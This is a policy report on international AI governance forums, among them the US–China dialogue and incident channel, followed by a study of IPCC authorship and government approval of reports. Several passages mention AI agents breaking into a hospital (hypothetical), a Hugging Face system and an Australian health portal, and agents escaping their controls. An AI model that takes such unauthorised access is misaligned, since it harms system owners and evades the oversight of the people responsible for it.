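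The most concrete project so far is a digital platform to speed up shipments of semiconductors, AI equipment and critical minerals by checking where they come from. The State Department plans to test it with Panama's ports and customs authorities and then extend it to other members. It expects to fund three projects, with $1 million to $50 million each. Specialists at the Forum for Cooperation on AI found this modest for the initiative's ambitions and noted that the initiative had no public roadmap. They also said many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to advanced American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

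China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. China also hosts the conference and expects to host the headquarters, so it has the most influence over who joins and what members do. China presents the organisation as a way for countries to build their own AI industries and narrow an "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club.

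The membership does not match that description very well. Specialists in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that large emerging economies made up much of the group, and that few African countries and no Western ones signed. Africa has some of the largest gaps in computing power, data and skills, so its governments would seem to be the natural audience. Some speakers thought the signing was mainly for show because it came with no clear commitments. They also thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. If so, governments can get much of what China offers without joining the group.

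The two forums are rivals, but not every country belongs to exactly one of them. Tanner and colleagues do not name the 29 countries, so their account does not show which governments, if any, have joined both. The Chinese-led organisation has no Western members, so only non-Western members of Pax Silica, such as Kazakhstan or those in Latin America, could belong to both.

Overlap with other forums is easier to find:

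- El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and its ambassador co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue in July. The United States leads the first and has criticised the second by name.
- Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica in June. In July its head of state was among the members of a new commission on AI led by Rwanda's president, the head of Salesforce and the head of ITU, which brings political leaders together with technology executives.
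- Germany belongs to both the G7 and Pax Silica and has a nominee on the safety report's advisory panel.
- India joined Pax Silica during its own summit in February and was a guest of the G7 in June.

For a middle-sized country, joining several forums is a sensible way to avoid depending on one patron. In New Delhi, Canada's minister described the predicament as a choice "between a hegemon and a hyperscaler", meaning a dominant state and a giant cloud company. But each forum takes staff and money, which small states lack. They may have to choose between forums earlier than Germany or India, even if neither the United States nor China demands it.

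### The US–China dialogue

The smallest forum includes only the two leading AI states, the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The governments had cooperated little on AI since 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

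The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's statement that the session was part of the two countries' economic consultations. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

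The United States and China have promised to talk and to warn each other, but they have accepted no common rules for AI companies. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

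Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that neither government put it in a written statement. Other states therefore have no text to consult if the two governments later disagree about what counts as a major operation.

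It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue met by the end of November. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that both governments had set the next session for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade talks (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, "US–China AI dialogue about to begin"). The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was not a session of the dialogue, so it would not meet the deadline on its own.

Before the incident channel can function, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, said Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to the task. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American hospital's computers. Beijing could warn Washington only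 if the company had noticed the intrusion and told the Chinese government, and if officials agreed that breaking into a hospital was serious enough to report.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides cautious about what they reveal. McGuire still saw value in talks that help each government understand the dangers.

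### The declaration of 22 countries

Governments outside the two leading AI states have also formed their own small groups. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual leaders' meeting, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". dpa-AFX, a German financial news service, credited the initiative to Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. The UN scientific panel released its brief on the Hugging Face break-in the same day.

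The declaration called on UN members to build on existing arrangements and explore a new international institution. The institution would set standards, make it possible to verify compliance and call governments together when AI systems reached certain levels of capability. Guterres welcomed the initiative, and its proposals are more specific than anything in the summary of the Global Dialogue. But the 22 governments promised only to explore the idea. They created no body and set no timetable.

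dpa-AFX does not name all the signatories. The United States is unlikely to be one of them, because Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Without American consent, inspectors could not enter the laboratories of OpenAI or Anthropic to verify anything. The signatories could still draft standards, rehearse how verification might work and apply it to AI used in their own countries, so that a proposal would be ready if a serious accident changed opinion in Washington.

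The declaration also differs from the other small forums in how it treats outsiders. Its signatories asked all UN members to consider an institution that non-signatories could help design, whereas Pax Silica's members were arranging benefits mainly for themselves. Whether a small group excludes others depends on what it does later as well as on who took part at the start.

### Speed, leverage and secrecy

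Small forums can start work quickly. US and Chinese officials held their first session about four months after Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue, while UN members took almost two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first full session of the Global Dialogue. But small forums do not always produce results quickly. By mid-November the US and China had still only agreed to establish their incident channel, and the 29 signatories in Shanghai had taken a year to agree on an organisation whose tasks remain vague.

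A stronger argument for selecting members is that it gives a forum leverage. If its members control something that others need, the forum can offer it as a reward for cooperation, as the United States can with chips and advanced models. Universal membership would weaken that incentive, because countries could get the benefits without accepting the conditions. But the same leverage makes it hard for a member of Pax Silica to object to the terms if it wants to keep its access to American models.

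The case for secrecy is the most convincing, at least for incidents. A company or government is more likely to admit that an AI agent has escaped its controls if the details won't reach 193 delegations and the press. Triolo thought the US–China channel could remain useful even when relations were tense, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

The UN warned that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". Most texts from these forums are voluntary, so they rarely impose binding rules on outsiders and usually affect them less directly. For example, in 2019 the G20 adopted AI principles drawn from those the OECD had agreed a month earlier. China, India and Indonesia, which are not OECD members, thus endorsed a text based on other governments' work. They could have refused it, but fully renegotiating the wording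 would have been much harder than accepting it.

Pax Silica could affect countries outside the group through trade. If its platform speeds up shipments for suppliers who can prove the origin of their minerals, a mining company in one of these countries might have to meet the same standard to keep its customers. Its government would have had no chance to comment on how much proof is reasonable or who should pay for it. The platform is still a pilot, so there is time to consult the countries that supply the minerals.

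According to VOA, the Australian government said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health data portals. Even if the US–China channel had been working, it would not necessarily have carried a warning to Australia, which is not part of it. As a close American ally, Australia could expect the United States to share what it knew, but a country such as Tanzania or Bolivia would have less reason to expect this.

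The UN's advisory body had proposed that governments use a universal dialogue to voluntarily share information about incidents that exceeded a state's capacity to respond. American and Chinese officials could still exchange technical details in private, then tell the Global Dialogue what kind of incident had occurred and how other countries could protect themselves. Those countries would get useful information without access to a company's secrets, but they would not be able to decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

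## Who writes the IPCC's climate reports

The IPCC is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), unlike the forums in the previous section, which admit only chosen governments. All 195 of its member governments can nominate scientists to write its reports. Bangladesh, Egypt and Ethiopia have the same right to nominate as Germany or Japan, though they cannot nominate anyone to the AI safety report's advisory panel. IPCC authors still come disproportionately from a few rich countries. Around 70 of the next assessment's authors work in Africa, which has 54 member states, while 59 work in the United Kingdom.

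The authors are volunteers in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to reduce emissions. The three main reports of the seventh assessment are due by 2029.

### How the IPCC chooses authors

In March 2025, the IPCC's secretary invited author nominations from member governments, observer organisations and members of the Bureau, the group that governments elect to lead the scientific work. A letter about the process (IPCC, 2025) went to each country's "focal point", the office that handles IPCC business, which is often the environment ministry or the national weather service. If a country had not designated a focal point, the letter went to its foreign ministry.

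Suppose a hydrologist at a university in Malawi wants to help write a chapter on water. She fills in a form, prepares a CV in English of no more than four pages, and contacts Malawi's focal point. That office might forward every application, forward only some, or fail to reply. If it doesn't reply, she could ask an observer organisation to nominate her instead. Future Earth, an international research network, nominated 27 researchers for the seventh assessment, and five (19%) became authors or review editors. The IPCC appointed a similar share of all nominees, 664 of 3,771 (18%).

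The leaders of each working group, two co-chairs and seven or eight vice-chairs, select the authors. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), they choose mainly from the nominees but can add other experts whose publications they know. They must aim for a range of scientific views, a balance of regions and genders, and a mixture of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. Each group of authors should include "at least one and normally two or more" experts from developing countries. Afterwards, the leaders report to the member governments on how far they achieved these aims.

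The minimum number of authors from developing countries is low. A chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors and six to 16 lead authors, so two people from developing countries might make up only a ninth of the team. Governments first required one developing-country author per chapter in 1993, and the IPCC now aims for an equal split between developed and developing countries. Ko Barrett, a vice-chair during the sixth assessment, said there was no quota for nationality and that expertise came first.

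The rule also doesn't define what makes someone an expert "from" a developing country. Six people who had worked in the technical support units, which organise the writing for each working group, describe this problem in *Back to basics for the IPCC* (Slade, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). The selectors had to decide whether people born in the global south still represented it after many years of living and working in the north. If such people count, two researchers at Oxford could satisfy the rule.

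### How regions share the Bureau

The Bureau's members choose the authors, so governments have reason to care who sits on it. Only governments can nominate candidates, and each has one vote in a secret ballot. Under the election rules in IPCC (2022), the Bureau has 34 members. The chair represents no region, and six WMO regions share the other 33 seats. These regions differ from the UN regional groups. For example, Indonesia shares a region with Australia, and Jordan and Syria are in the Europe region.

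| WMO region | Member states | Bureau seats | Ratio by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 7 | 0.8 |
| Asia | 32 | 6 | 1.1 |
| South America | 12 | 4 | 2.0 |
| North America, Central America and the Caribbean | 23 | 4 | 1.0 |
| South-West Pacific | 22 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Europe | 52 | 8 | 0.9 |

South America has twice its proportional share of seats, and every other region is fairly close to its proportional share. The split is much less even by population, since the Asian region has about half of the world's people but only 18% of the regional seats. The numbers probably came from bargaining rather than a formula. In IPCC (2012), the secretariat reminded governments that they had adopted the election rules in 2006 as a compromise, after talks that began in 2003.

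Other rules prevent regions from being excluded from the most important posts. One co-chair of each working group must come from a developing country. Every region must be represented in each working group's leadership and on the executive committee, which handles urgent business. If a region has no one in a working group's leadership, the Bureau gains an extra seat.

The order of voting also affects who can be elected. Governments fill the highest posts first, and once a region has won all its seats, its remaining candidates drop off the ballot. If South American candidates won four of the earlier contests, even a well-qualified Peruvian scientist could not stand for a later post. IISD reported that in the 2023 election each round could change the list of candidates for the next, so governments kept nominating and re-nominating people.

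The Bureau's chair, the British energy researcher Jim Skea, says in African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) that nearly two thirds of its current members come from developing countries. Most authors still work in the north, but that would be hard to blame on a northern majority in the Bureau, which selects them.

However, bureau members with the same title do not always have the same support. The government of one co-chair's country hosts and pays for the working group's technical support unit. According to Slade and colleagues, this has in practice been the developed country's government. During the sixth assessment, some of the unit's staff worked alongside the co-chair from the developing country, and that country paid for some of them directly.

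### Author numbers since 1990

Carbon Brief, a climate news site, has counted IPCC authors by the country of their institution because the IPCC did not publish authors' citizenship for its early reports. The figures for the first and sixth assessments come from *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023), and those for the seventh come from Tandon's later analysis.

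| Assessment | Countries with authors | Share of authors at institutions in the global south |
|---|---|---|
| First (1990) | About 20 | 11% |
| Sixth (2021–23) | 87 | 38% |
| Seventh (due by 2029) | 90 | 42% |

The 42% is a record for a full assessment, although some single reports have had a higher share. Most of the decline in the north's share since 1990 has come from North America. Almost 30% of the first assessment's authors worked in the United States, compared with about 10% of the sixth's.

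In the seventh assessment, the United Kingdom has the most authors (59), followed by the United States (55), Australia (34), Germany (32) and China (29). The United States had 74 when the IPCC chose the sixth assessment's authors in 2018. In 2025, the Trump administration disrupted the usual federal process for nominating American authors. The drop in American authors explains little of the south's gain, because adding 19 more would lower the southern share only from 42% to 41%.

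Half of the authors are from the south when counted by citizenship. That is higher than the share counted by where they work, because about 50 more authors hold southern citizenship than work in the south. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief that researchers from the south often find it easier to apply through a northern institution. Authors who move from one southern country to another do not add to the difference. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship work outside India, but any who work in Nepal or Malaysia count as southern by either method.

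The IPCC's own figures also show progress. The share of authors from developing countries and economies in transition, which include some countries in eastern Europe, rose from 44% in the sixth assessment to 51% in the seventh. The IPCC counts 111 countries, while Tandon counts 90, probably because the IPCC goes by citizenship.

None of these measures shows how many authors come from poor countries. Countries that the World Bank classed as low or lower-middle income had about half of the world's people but only 14% of the sixth assessment's authors. The rest of the south's share came from richer developing countries such as Brazil, China and South Africa.

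### Countries that nominate nobody

*Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) counts authors by country across the first four assessments. Australia and New Zealand had five times the global average number of authors. Both have long had members on the IPCC Bureau and have established procedures for finding candidates. Focal points in other rich countries also keep lists of former authors, circulate the call for nominations among universities or ask expert committees to choose nominees.

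Many poorer countries lack the staff for this. An IPCC survey from 2009 found that more than 90% of focal points in developed countries had nominated someone for the fourth assessment, compared with half of those in developing countries and economies in transition. At the seventh assessment's success rate of 18%, a government that nominated 50 people could expect about nine authors. A government that nominated nobody would depend on observer organisations or the Bureau to find its scientists.

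Some focal points also make it hard for qualified people to get nominated. An African author of the sixth assessment told Tandon that their focal point never replied, so they applied through an observer organisation. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, said that in some countries applicants had to be "friendly" to the government. Although governments cannot choose the authors, they can keep critics out of the pool of candidates unless someone else nominates them.

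A country can also nominate an expert who works elsewhere. Yamina Saheb, an energy policy analyst with French and Algerian citizenship, lives and works in Paris. The French focal point warned her that competition among French candidates would be extremely tough and suggested that Algeria nominate her instead, with French support. She became a lead author, which gave Algeria an author with Algerian citizenship but did not give any Algerian institution experience of the IPCC.

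Better procedures would not close the whole gap, because countries with well-organised ministries usually also have more climate scientists. The United States spends more than 2.5% of its national income on research and development, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa spends more than 1%. Selectors also look at publication records. Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique, told Tandon that this counts against African scientists, who are less likely to publish in leading journals.

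How well represented Africa looks therefore depends on the comparison. About 10% of the seventh assessment's authors work in Africa, compared with 7.5% of the UN AI panel's members. That 10% is only 0.4 times Africa's share of IPCC member states. But it is about 10 times Africans' share of authors in the published climate literature, which was only about 1% according to Carbon Brief research cited by African Arguments. If the selectors went by publications alone, Africa would probably lose most of its seats.

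### Unequal influence within a chapter

Authors on the same chapter have different amounts of control over it. The two coordinating lead authors edit the whole text and often help draft the summary for policymakers. Lead authors write particular sections, and review editors check that the team has dealt with reviewers' comments. The IPCC usually pairs a coordinating lead author from a developed country with one from a developing country. In interviews with researchers, participants have consistently said that the coordinating lead author from the developed country leads the work.

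Lead authors can also ask other experts for text, graphs or data. These contributing authors do not attend the meetings and are often colleagues of the lead authors who recruit them. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar found that 90% of contributing authors in the first four assessments came from the industrialised countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate treaty. Carbon Brief leaves contributing authors out of its counts, so its figures probably understate how much of the material comes from the global North.

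Another inequality comes from the authors' education. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) traced the careers of the people who wrote the fifth assessment's report on reducing emissions, and found that many authors who counted as southern had come through academic and professional networks in the north. This does not make them less knowledgeable about their own countries, but a team with many nationalities may have learned to approach climate policy in much the same way.

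#### Time and money

The IPCC does not pay its authors, although the work can take several months in total over an assessment of five to seven years. Its trust fund pays for authors from developing countries and economies in transition to travel to meetings, and the secretariat can also help candidates from these countries attend Bureau elections. But the fund does not pay universities to cover an author's teaching. Some authors in rich countries also have research assistants to find papers and organise references, and authors elsewhere can rarely afford this help.

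Slade and colleagues report that the trust fund's travel itineraries were sometimes so long and exhausting that people could not take part in the meetings.

The best available figures on these barriers come from a survey that the IPCC's task group on gender sent to 1,520 contributors. It received 533 replies, a response rate of 35%. Among the barriers that respondents reported were:

- lack of time (55%)
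- lack of confidence to challenge others (32%)
- difficulty getting access to computers or research materials (31%)
- too little financial support from their own country (31%)
- limited writing skills (24%)

Only 65% of respondents agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. The survey was mainly about gender. Just 9% of the replies, or about 48, came from Africa, so the 65% largely reflects the views of people from other regions. The survey also could not reach scientists whom the IPCC had never selected, so it probably understates the barriers to being selected.

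Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the working group on impacts, said that participation dropped noticeably as the sixth assessment went on, especially among authors with the fewest resources. The pandemic and three extra reports had made the assessment unusually long. An author who stops contributing after two years still appears in the statistics as a full member of the team.

#### Journals and language

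Many climate journals charge for access, and universities in poorer countries often cannot afford the subscriptions, which leaves authors there unable to read some of the research they need to assess. During the sixth assessment, the IPCC arranged for authors from the south to use the library of the UN Environment Programme. According to Slade and colleagues, these authors could not run their own searches and had to send requests to librarians. The library lacked many of the papers they needed, so they often had to ask northern colleagues for copies.

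This arrangement took time and also limited which papers an author saw. A lead author in Ghana who relied on a colleague in Germany to send papers would mostly see papers she could request by name or that the colleague already knew about. She would be less likely to find an unfamiliar study that might change the chapter's conclusion.

The American Geophysical Union, a large scientific society, has since opened its journals to the seventh assessment's authors, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. The authors also need papers from many other publishers.

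Authors also work in English. Saheb told Tandon that authors could officially cite research in any UN language, but in practice nearly everything was in English. Less fluent speakers may struggle to interrupt in fast discussions. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a French scientist who co-chaired the working group on physical science, noticed that people who had grown up in Europe or the United States readily disagreed with the person leading a session, while some colleagues, particularly from Asia, waited to be invited to speak. She hired a company to train authors in running more inclusive meetings, and found it very useful.

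#### Competence or circumstances?

Some IPCC authors think the push for balance has gone too far. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and asked participants for their views. Some said that only about half of an author team contributed meaningfully, and some blamed the appointment of developing-country scientists who lacked the necessary expertise. If they were right, adding more such authors would give the other authors more work without improving the report.

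Slade and colleagues agree that inactive authors frustrated their co-authors during the sixth assessment, but list many possible reasons for inactivity, including illness, war and employers who would not release staff from other duties. A chapter leader may not know whether someone has stopped contributing for lack of expertise or for lack of time and journal access. Better support would at least make the reason easier to identify.

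Developing countries are even less well represented among reviewers than among authors. IPCC data from the second to the fifth assessment show that their experts made up 28% of authors but only 13% of reviewers, and their share of reviewers fell to 11% in the fifth. In the fourth assessment's report on impacts, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Finland supplied 529 of the 1,162 reviewers. Influencing a report through review takes relatively little effort, since anyone with the relevant expertise can point out a missing study without joining the author team. Reviewing also lets officials see the text before their government has to approve it.

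Studies of IPCC authorship give good evidence that participation is unequal, but they do not show how much this has changed the reports. Researchers could compare chapters on similar topics whose teams had different balances of northern and southern authors, to see whether the more balanced teams cited more southern research or reached different conclusions. Any difference might still have another cause, because the selectors might have put more southern authors on the chapters for which the most southern research existed.

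### Proposals from former staff

Slade and colleagues concentrated on changes that the IPCC could make without rewriting its main procedures, because all 195 governments would have to agree on those. Their proposals included:

- **Nominations:** Co-chairs should ask for more candidates when the pool is too narrow, and governments should support focal points and observer organisations in finding them.
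- **Journals:** Every author should be able to search the literature and open papers directly.
- **Trust fund:** Travel should be less exhausting, and the fund should also cover computers and software. A year of broadband and the software for online meetings could cost less than one flight.
- **Time:** The IPCC should produce fewer reports in each assessment and ask institutions in developing countries what would help them release staff.
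- **Training and credit:** Newcomers should get a proper introduction to the process. Junior researchers who do as much scientific work as lead authors should get equivalent recognition.
- **Technology:** The secretariat should investigate whether AI tools could help authors deal with the growing volume of research, including work in languages other than English.

Improving authors' access to journals looks like the best first step. It would help hundreds of authors at once, and publishers have already shown that they can provide it. Giving authors more time would be harder, because governments want more reports and the IPCC does not employ the authors.

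The former staff also want the IPCC to expect authors to step down if they cannot contribute. This could conflict with the aim of balance. During the sixth assessment, some Bureau members hesitated to change chapter teams in case governments complained about representation, and the selectors rarely removed anyone. Replacing an inactive author with another scientist from the same region would reduce the conflict, but only if the IPCC had enough nominees from that region.

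Skea told African Arguments that the IPCC had made good progress but was "not quite there yet". His priorities were to improve the quality of participation in meetings and to increase diversity within regions, so that a few countries did not dominate. The seventh assessment shows this lack of diversity within regions, as ten of its roughly 70 authors in Africa work at the University of Cape Town.

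Skea also said that correcting the imbalance in world science was beyond the IPCC's mandate and capacity. The IPCC can look harder for qualified scientists in Malawi, pay for their travel and give them access to journals, but it cannot fund the university posts and research projects that would produce more of them.

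## How governments approve the IPCC's reports

Governments decide which topics the IPCC's authors must cover and agree the wording of the most widely read part of each report, though they cannot choose the authors. They make these decisions by consensus, in meetings that every member government may attend. A country with few authors can therefore still influence the report if it can send people to these meetings and keep them there until the end.

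### From the outline to the final wording

The member governments meet in plenary about twice a year. They set the budget and timetable, elect the Bureau when a new assessment begins, and approve each report's outline, which lists its chapters and topics. Disputes about wording start with the outline. *Governmental approval*, a study of the procedure, describes delegates testing how different audiences might read each term. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel".

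In February 2025, governments met in Hangzhou, China, to agree on the outlines for the seventh assessment. Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a Hungarian vice-chair of the IPCC, complained afterwards that delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) ("Trump's move could do enormous damage to the global climate cause"). An outline still leaves the authors considerable freedom in how they treat each topic.

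Each working group then writes a full report, a technical summary and a much shorter summary for policymakers. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes three rounds of review, first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone. At the end, governments accept the full report as a whole but go through the summary for policymakers line by line, a step called plenary approval.

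An approval session normally lasts about five days. Hughes (2024) describes the process in *The Politics of Approval*, based on interviews and her own observation. Staff project a passage onto a screen, and its authors join the co-chairs on the platform to explain the evidence. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each change is consistent with the underlying chapter. If delegates cannot agree, a smaller group of delegates and authors drafts a compromise and brings it back to the plenary, where the argument can reopen.

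Under the rules, governments should make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a government can have its differing view recorded. At a 1995 session in Madrid, Saudi Arabia repeatedly objected to one sentence but gave way when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

The authors' role makes it hard for governments to reverse a finding. In 2007, for example, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the statement that human greenhouse gas emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming. One suggestion was to remove "very", but the published summary kept it.

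Governments can more easily change the emphasis. When they approved the 2022 summary on reducing emissions, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about emissions. A call to cut unabated emissions still allows countries to burn fossil fuels with equipment that captures the carbon. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during the session, and Hughes suspects that some governments wanted to make it harder to use.

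### The income groups removed in 2014

The best-known dispute was over the fifth assessment's report on reducing emissions, which governments considered in Berlin in April 2014. The draft summary had figures and paragraphs that grouped countries by income and compared the groups' emissions. The UN climate treaty instead divides countries into industrialised countries (Annex I) and all others. Only the industrialised countries had emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol.

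Governments were then negotiating the successor to Kyoto, which became the Paris Agreement. The treaty's categories put China and Malawi in the same group. Grouping countries by income would separate the two and could strengthen the case for asking China to accept obligations that Malawi would not have.

Governments' written comments on the draft had already shown the disagreement, with each side wanting the measure that made its own group look less responsible. In one comment, which Hughes identifies as a developed-country position, a government objected to a statement that developed countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change. It said that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft stressed growth between 2000 and 2010, and asked for figures on longer periods and on emissions per person.

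A contact group, one of the smaller drafting groups, worked on the passage over three days but failed to agree. Governments then deleted four figures, all the related paragraphs and every reference to the matching parts of the full report. Opponents of grouping countries by income said they feared that policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations. Hughes describes these opponents as developing countries with growing economies and emissions, but published accounts of contact groups do not name individual countries.

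The printed summary therefore did not compare emissions by income group. The analysis stayed in the full report, which governments do not edit, and some of the authors published the deleted figures in the journal *Science*. A minister who read only the summary would not know that these figures existed.

Ottmar Edenhofer co-chaired the working group. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a statement from PIK, his research institute in Potsdam, he said the real challenge was less the procedure than how the IPCC handled the entanglement of facts and values. The choice of country groups is an example of that entanglement. Countries can reasonably be sorted by income or by treaty category, and emissions data cannot settle which a summary should use.

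### Who attends and who speaks

Every member government may attend an approval session, but many do not. Hughes counted attendance at the sessions where the IPCC approved the synthesis report that ends each assessment. On average, 111 governments attended, with 2.5 delegates each, and only 42 countries attended every session for which she had an attendance list. Of the 177 countries that came at least once, 104 had a single delegate.

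The IPCC's trust fund pays for only one delegate from each developing country. A lone delegate cannot attend two contact groups at once or stay alert through several nights of negotiation. Some small island states coordinate so that one delegate presents their shared position in one contact group while another delegate covers a second.

No complete public transcripts of the approval sessions exist, so researchers count how often each government is mentioned in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service with access to the sessions. The table gives Hughes's figures for the sessions where governments approved the sixth assessment's three main summaries.

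| Governments | Share of recorded interventions |
|---|---|
| EU and its 27 member states | 24% |
| India | 15% |
| Saudi Arabia | 11% |
| United States | 9% |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Trinidad and Tobago | 6% |
| China | 3% |

All other governments together made about a third of the interventions. The three Caribbean states spoke roughly twice as much as China, even though they have few scientists among the authors. They often intervened to support the authors or to draw attention to the 1.5°C warming limit and climate damage. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four delegates to the final session, three of them from Climate Analytics, a research institute. A small government can therefore be prominent if it cares enough about the subject and finds outside help.

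These counts measure how active a government was, not whether it succeeded. A government that asks for the same word seven times is counted seven times even if the word is never adopted, and one that settles a problem privately might not be counted at all.

During the pandemic, governments approved the sixth assessment's three main summaries online, which let researchers test whether cheaper attendance would increase participation. In *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024) compared the size of delegations at these meetings with those at the fifth assessment's equivalent meetings, which were in person. To allow for growing interest in climate change, they subtracted the change in delegation size at the synthesis sessions, which were in person both times. Meeting online added about 1.5 delegates per country.

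Larger delegations generally spoke more, but not among countries whose time zones were far from Europe's. Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, sent eight delegates on average but said little. Only eight of the 106 hours of negotiation on the impacts summary fell within its office hours. Argentina, Indonesia and Malaysia also sent large delegations that rarely spoke, so online access alone is not enough to get countries to participate.

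Neither study sorts governments by national income, but other figures suggest that poorer countries are at a disadvantage. An average of 75 developing countries attended the IPCC's plenaries between 2014 and 2016, compared with 134 at the UN's annual climate conferences in the same period. Developing countries also tend to arrive less prepared. In an IPCC survey, about a third of focal points in developing countries and economies in transition said their government had reviewed none of the drafts for two successive assessments. One in eight focal points in developed countries said the same. Only 19 focal points from the first group replied, and Hughes thinks the true gap is probably wider.

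### When sessions overrun

Approval sessions often run late. In March 2023, delegates worked around the clock from Friday until Sunday evening to finish the sixth assessment's last summary, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Late sessions are hardest on small delegations, because a single delegate can't follow the text and also sleep, while a delegation of 15 can sleep in shifts.

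Ordinary plenaries overrun too, and the 2025 meeting in Hangzhou finished more than 30 hours late. By then many delegates from small island states and the least developed countries had gone home, so the others took the final decisions without them, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The IPCC works by consensus, so a government that leaves early loses its chance to block a decision. Staying might not have changed the outcome, because the governments that opposed them could still have blocked an agreement.

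Governments disagreed mainly about timing. Many governments, including European countries, small island states and the least developed countries, want all three main reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", which measures progress towards the Paris Agreement's goals. At the plenary in Addis Ababa in October 2026, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and five other countries wanted two of the reports to come out in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*.

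Supporters of the later date say that a tight schedule would exclude researchers and reviewers from the global south. The least developed countries have some of the fewest researchers, but they want the earlier date. Zambia suggested keeping the earlier date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Concern for representation can be sincere and still suit governments that would prefer the reports to be published after the stocktake.

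The Addis Ababa session was the sixth since 2024 to end without a timetable. Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended it on 16 October, after some delegates from developing countries and small islands had left to catch flights. Governments had also discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*. Governments could not agree on a budget either, so they did not adopt the proposal. The IPCC said it would resume the session as soon as possible but gave no date, and the authors are still writing the reports in the meantime.

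### The United States withdraws

The American government had been one of the most active at approval sessions, and its delegations to the sixth assessment's online sessions averaged 25 people, more than any other country's. In February 2025, the Trump administration stopped its delegation from travelling to Hangzhou. The delegation included Katherine Calvin, a federal scientist whom governments had elected to co-chair the working group on reducing emissions. The administration also stopped funding the IPCC and nominating authors, which scientists described as a withdrawal in all but name, according to E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*.

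The United States also missed the October 2025 plenary in Lima. It had never missed one before 2025. On 7 January 2026, the White House said in a memorandum that the country intended to leave both the IPCC and the UN climate treaty, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains.

The IPCC replied the next day that participation was voluntary and open "with or without a formal announcement". Leaving the IPCC therefore mostly means no longer taking part. A later American government could apparently return by sending a delegation, without ratifying anything or asking other members to readmit it.

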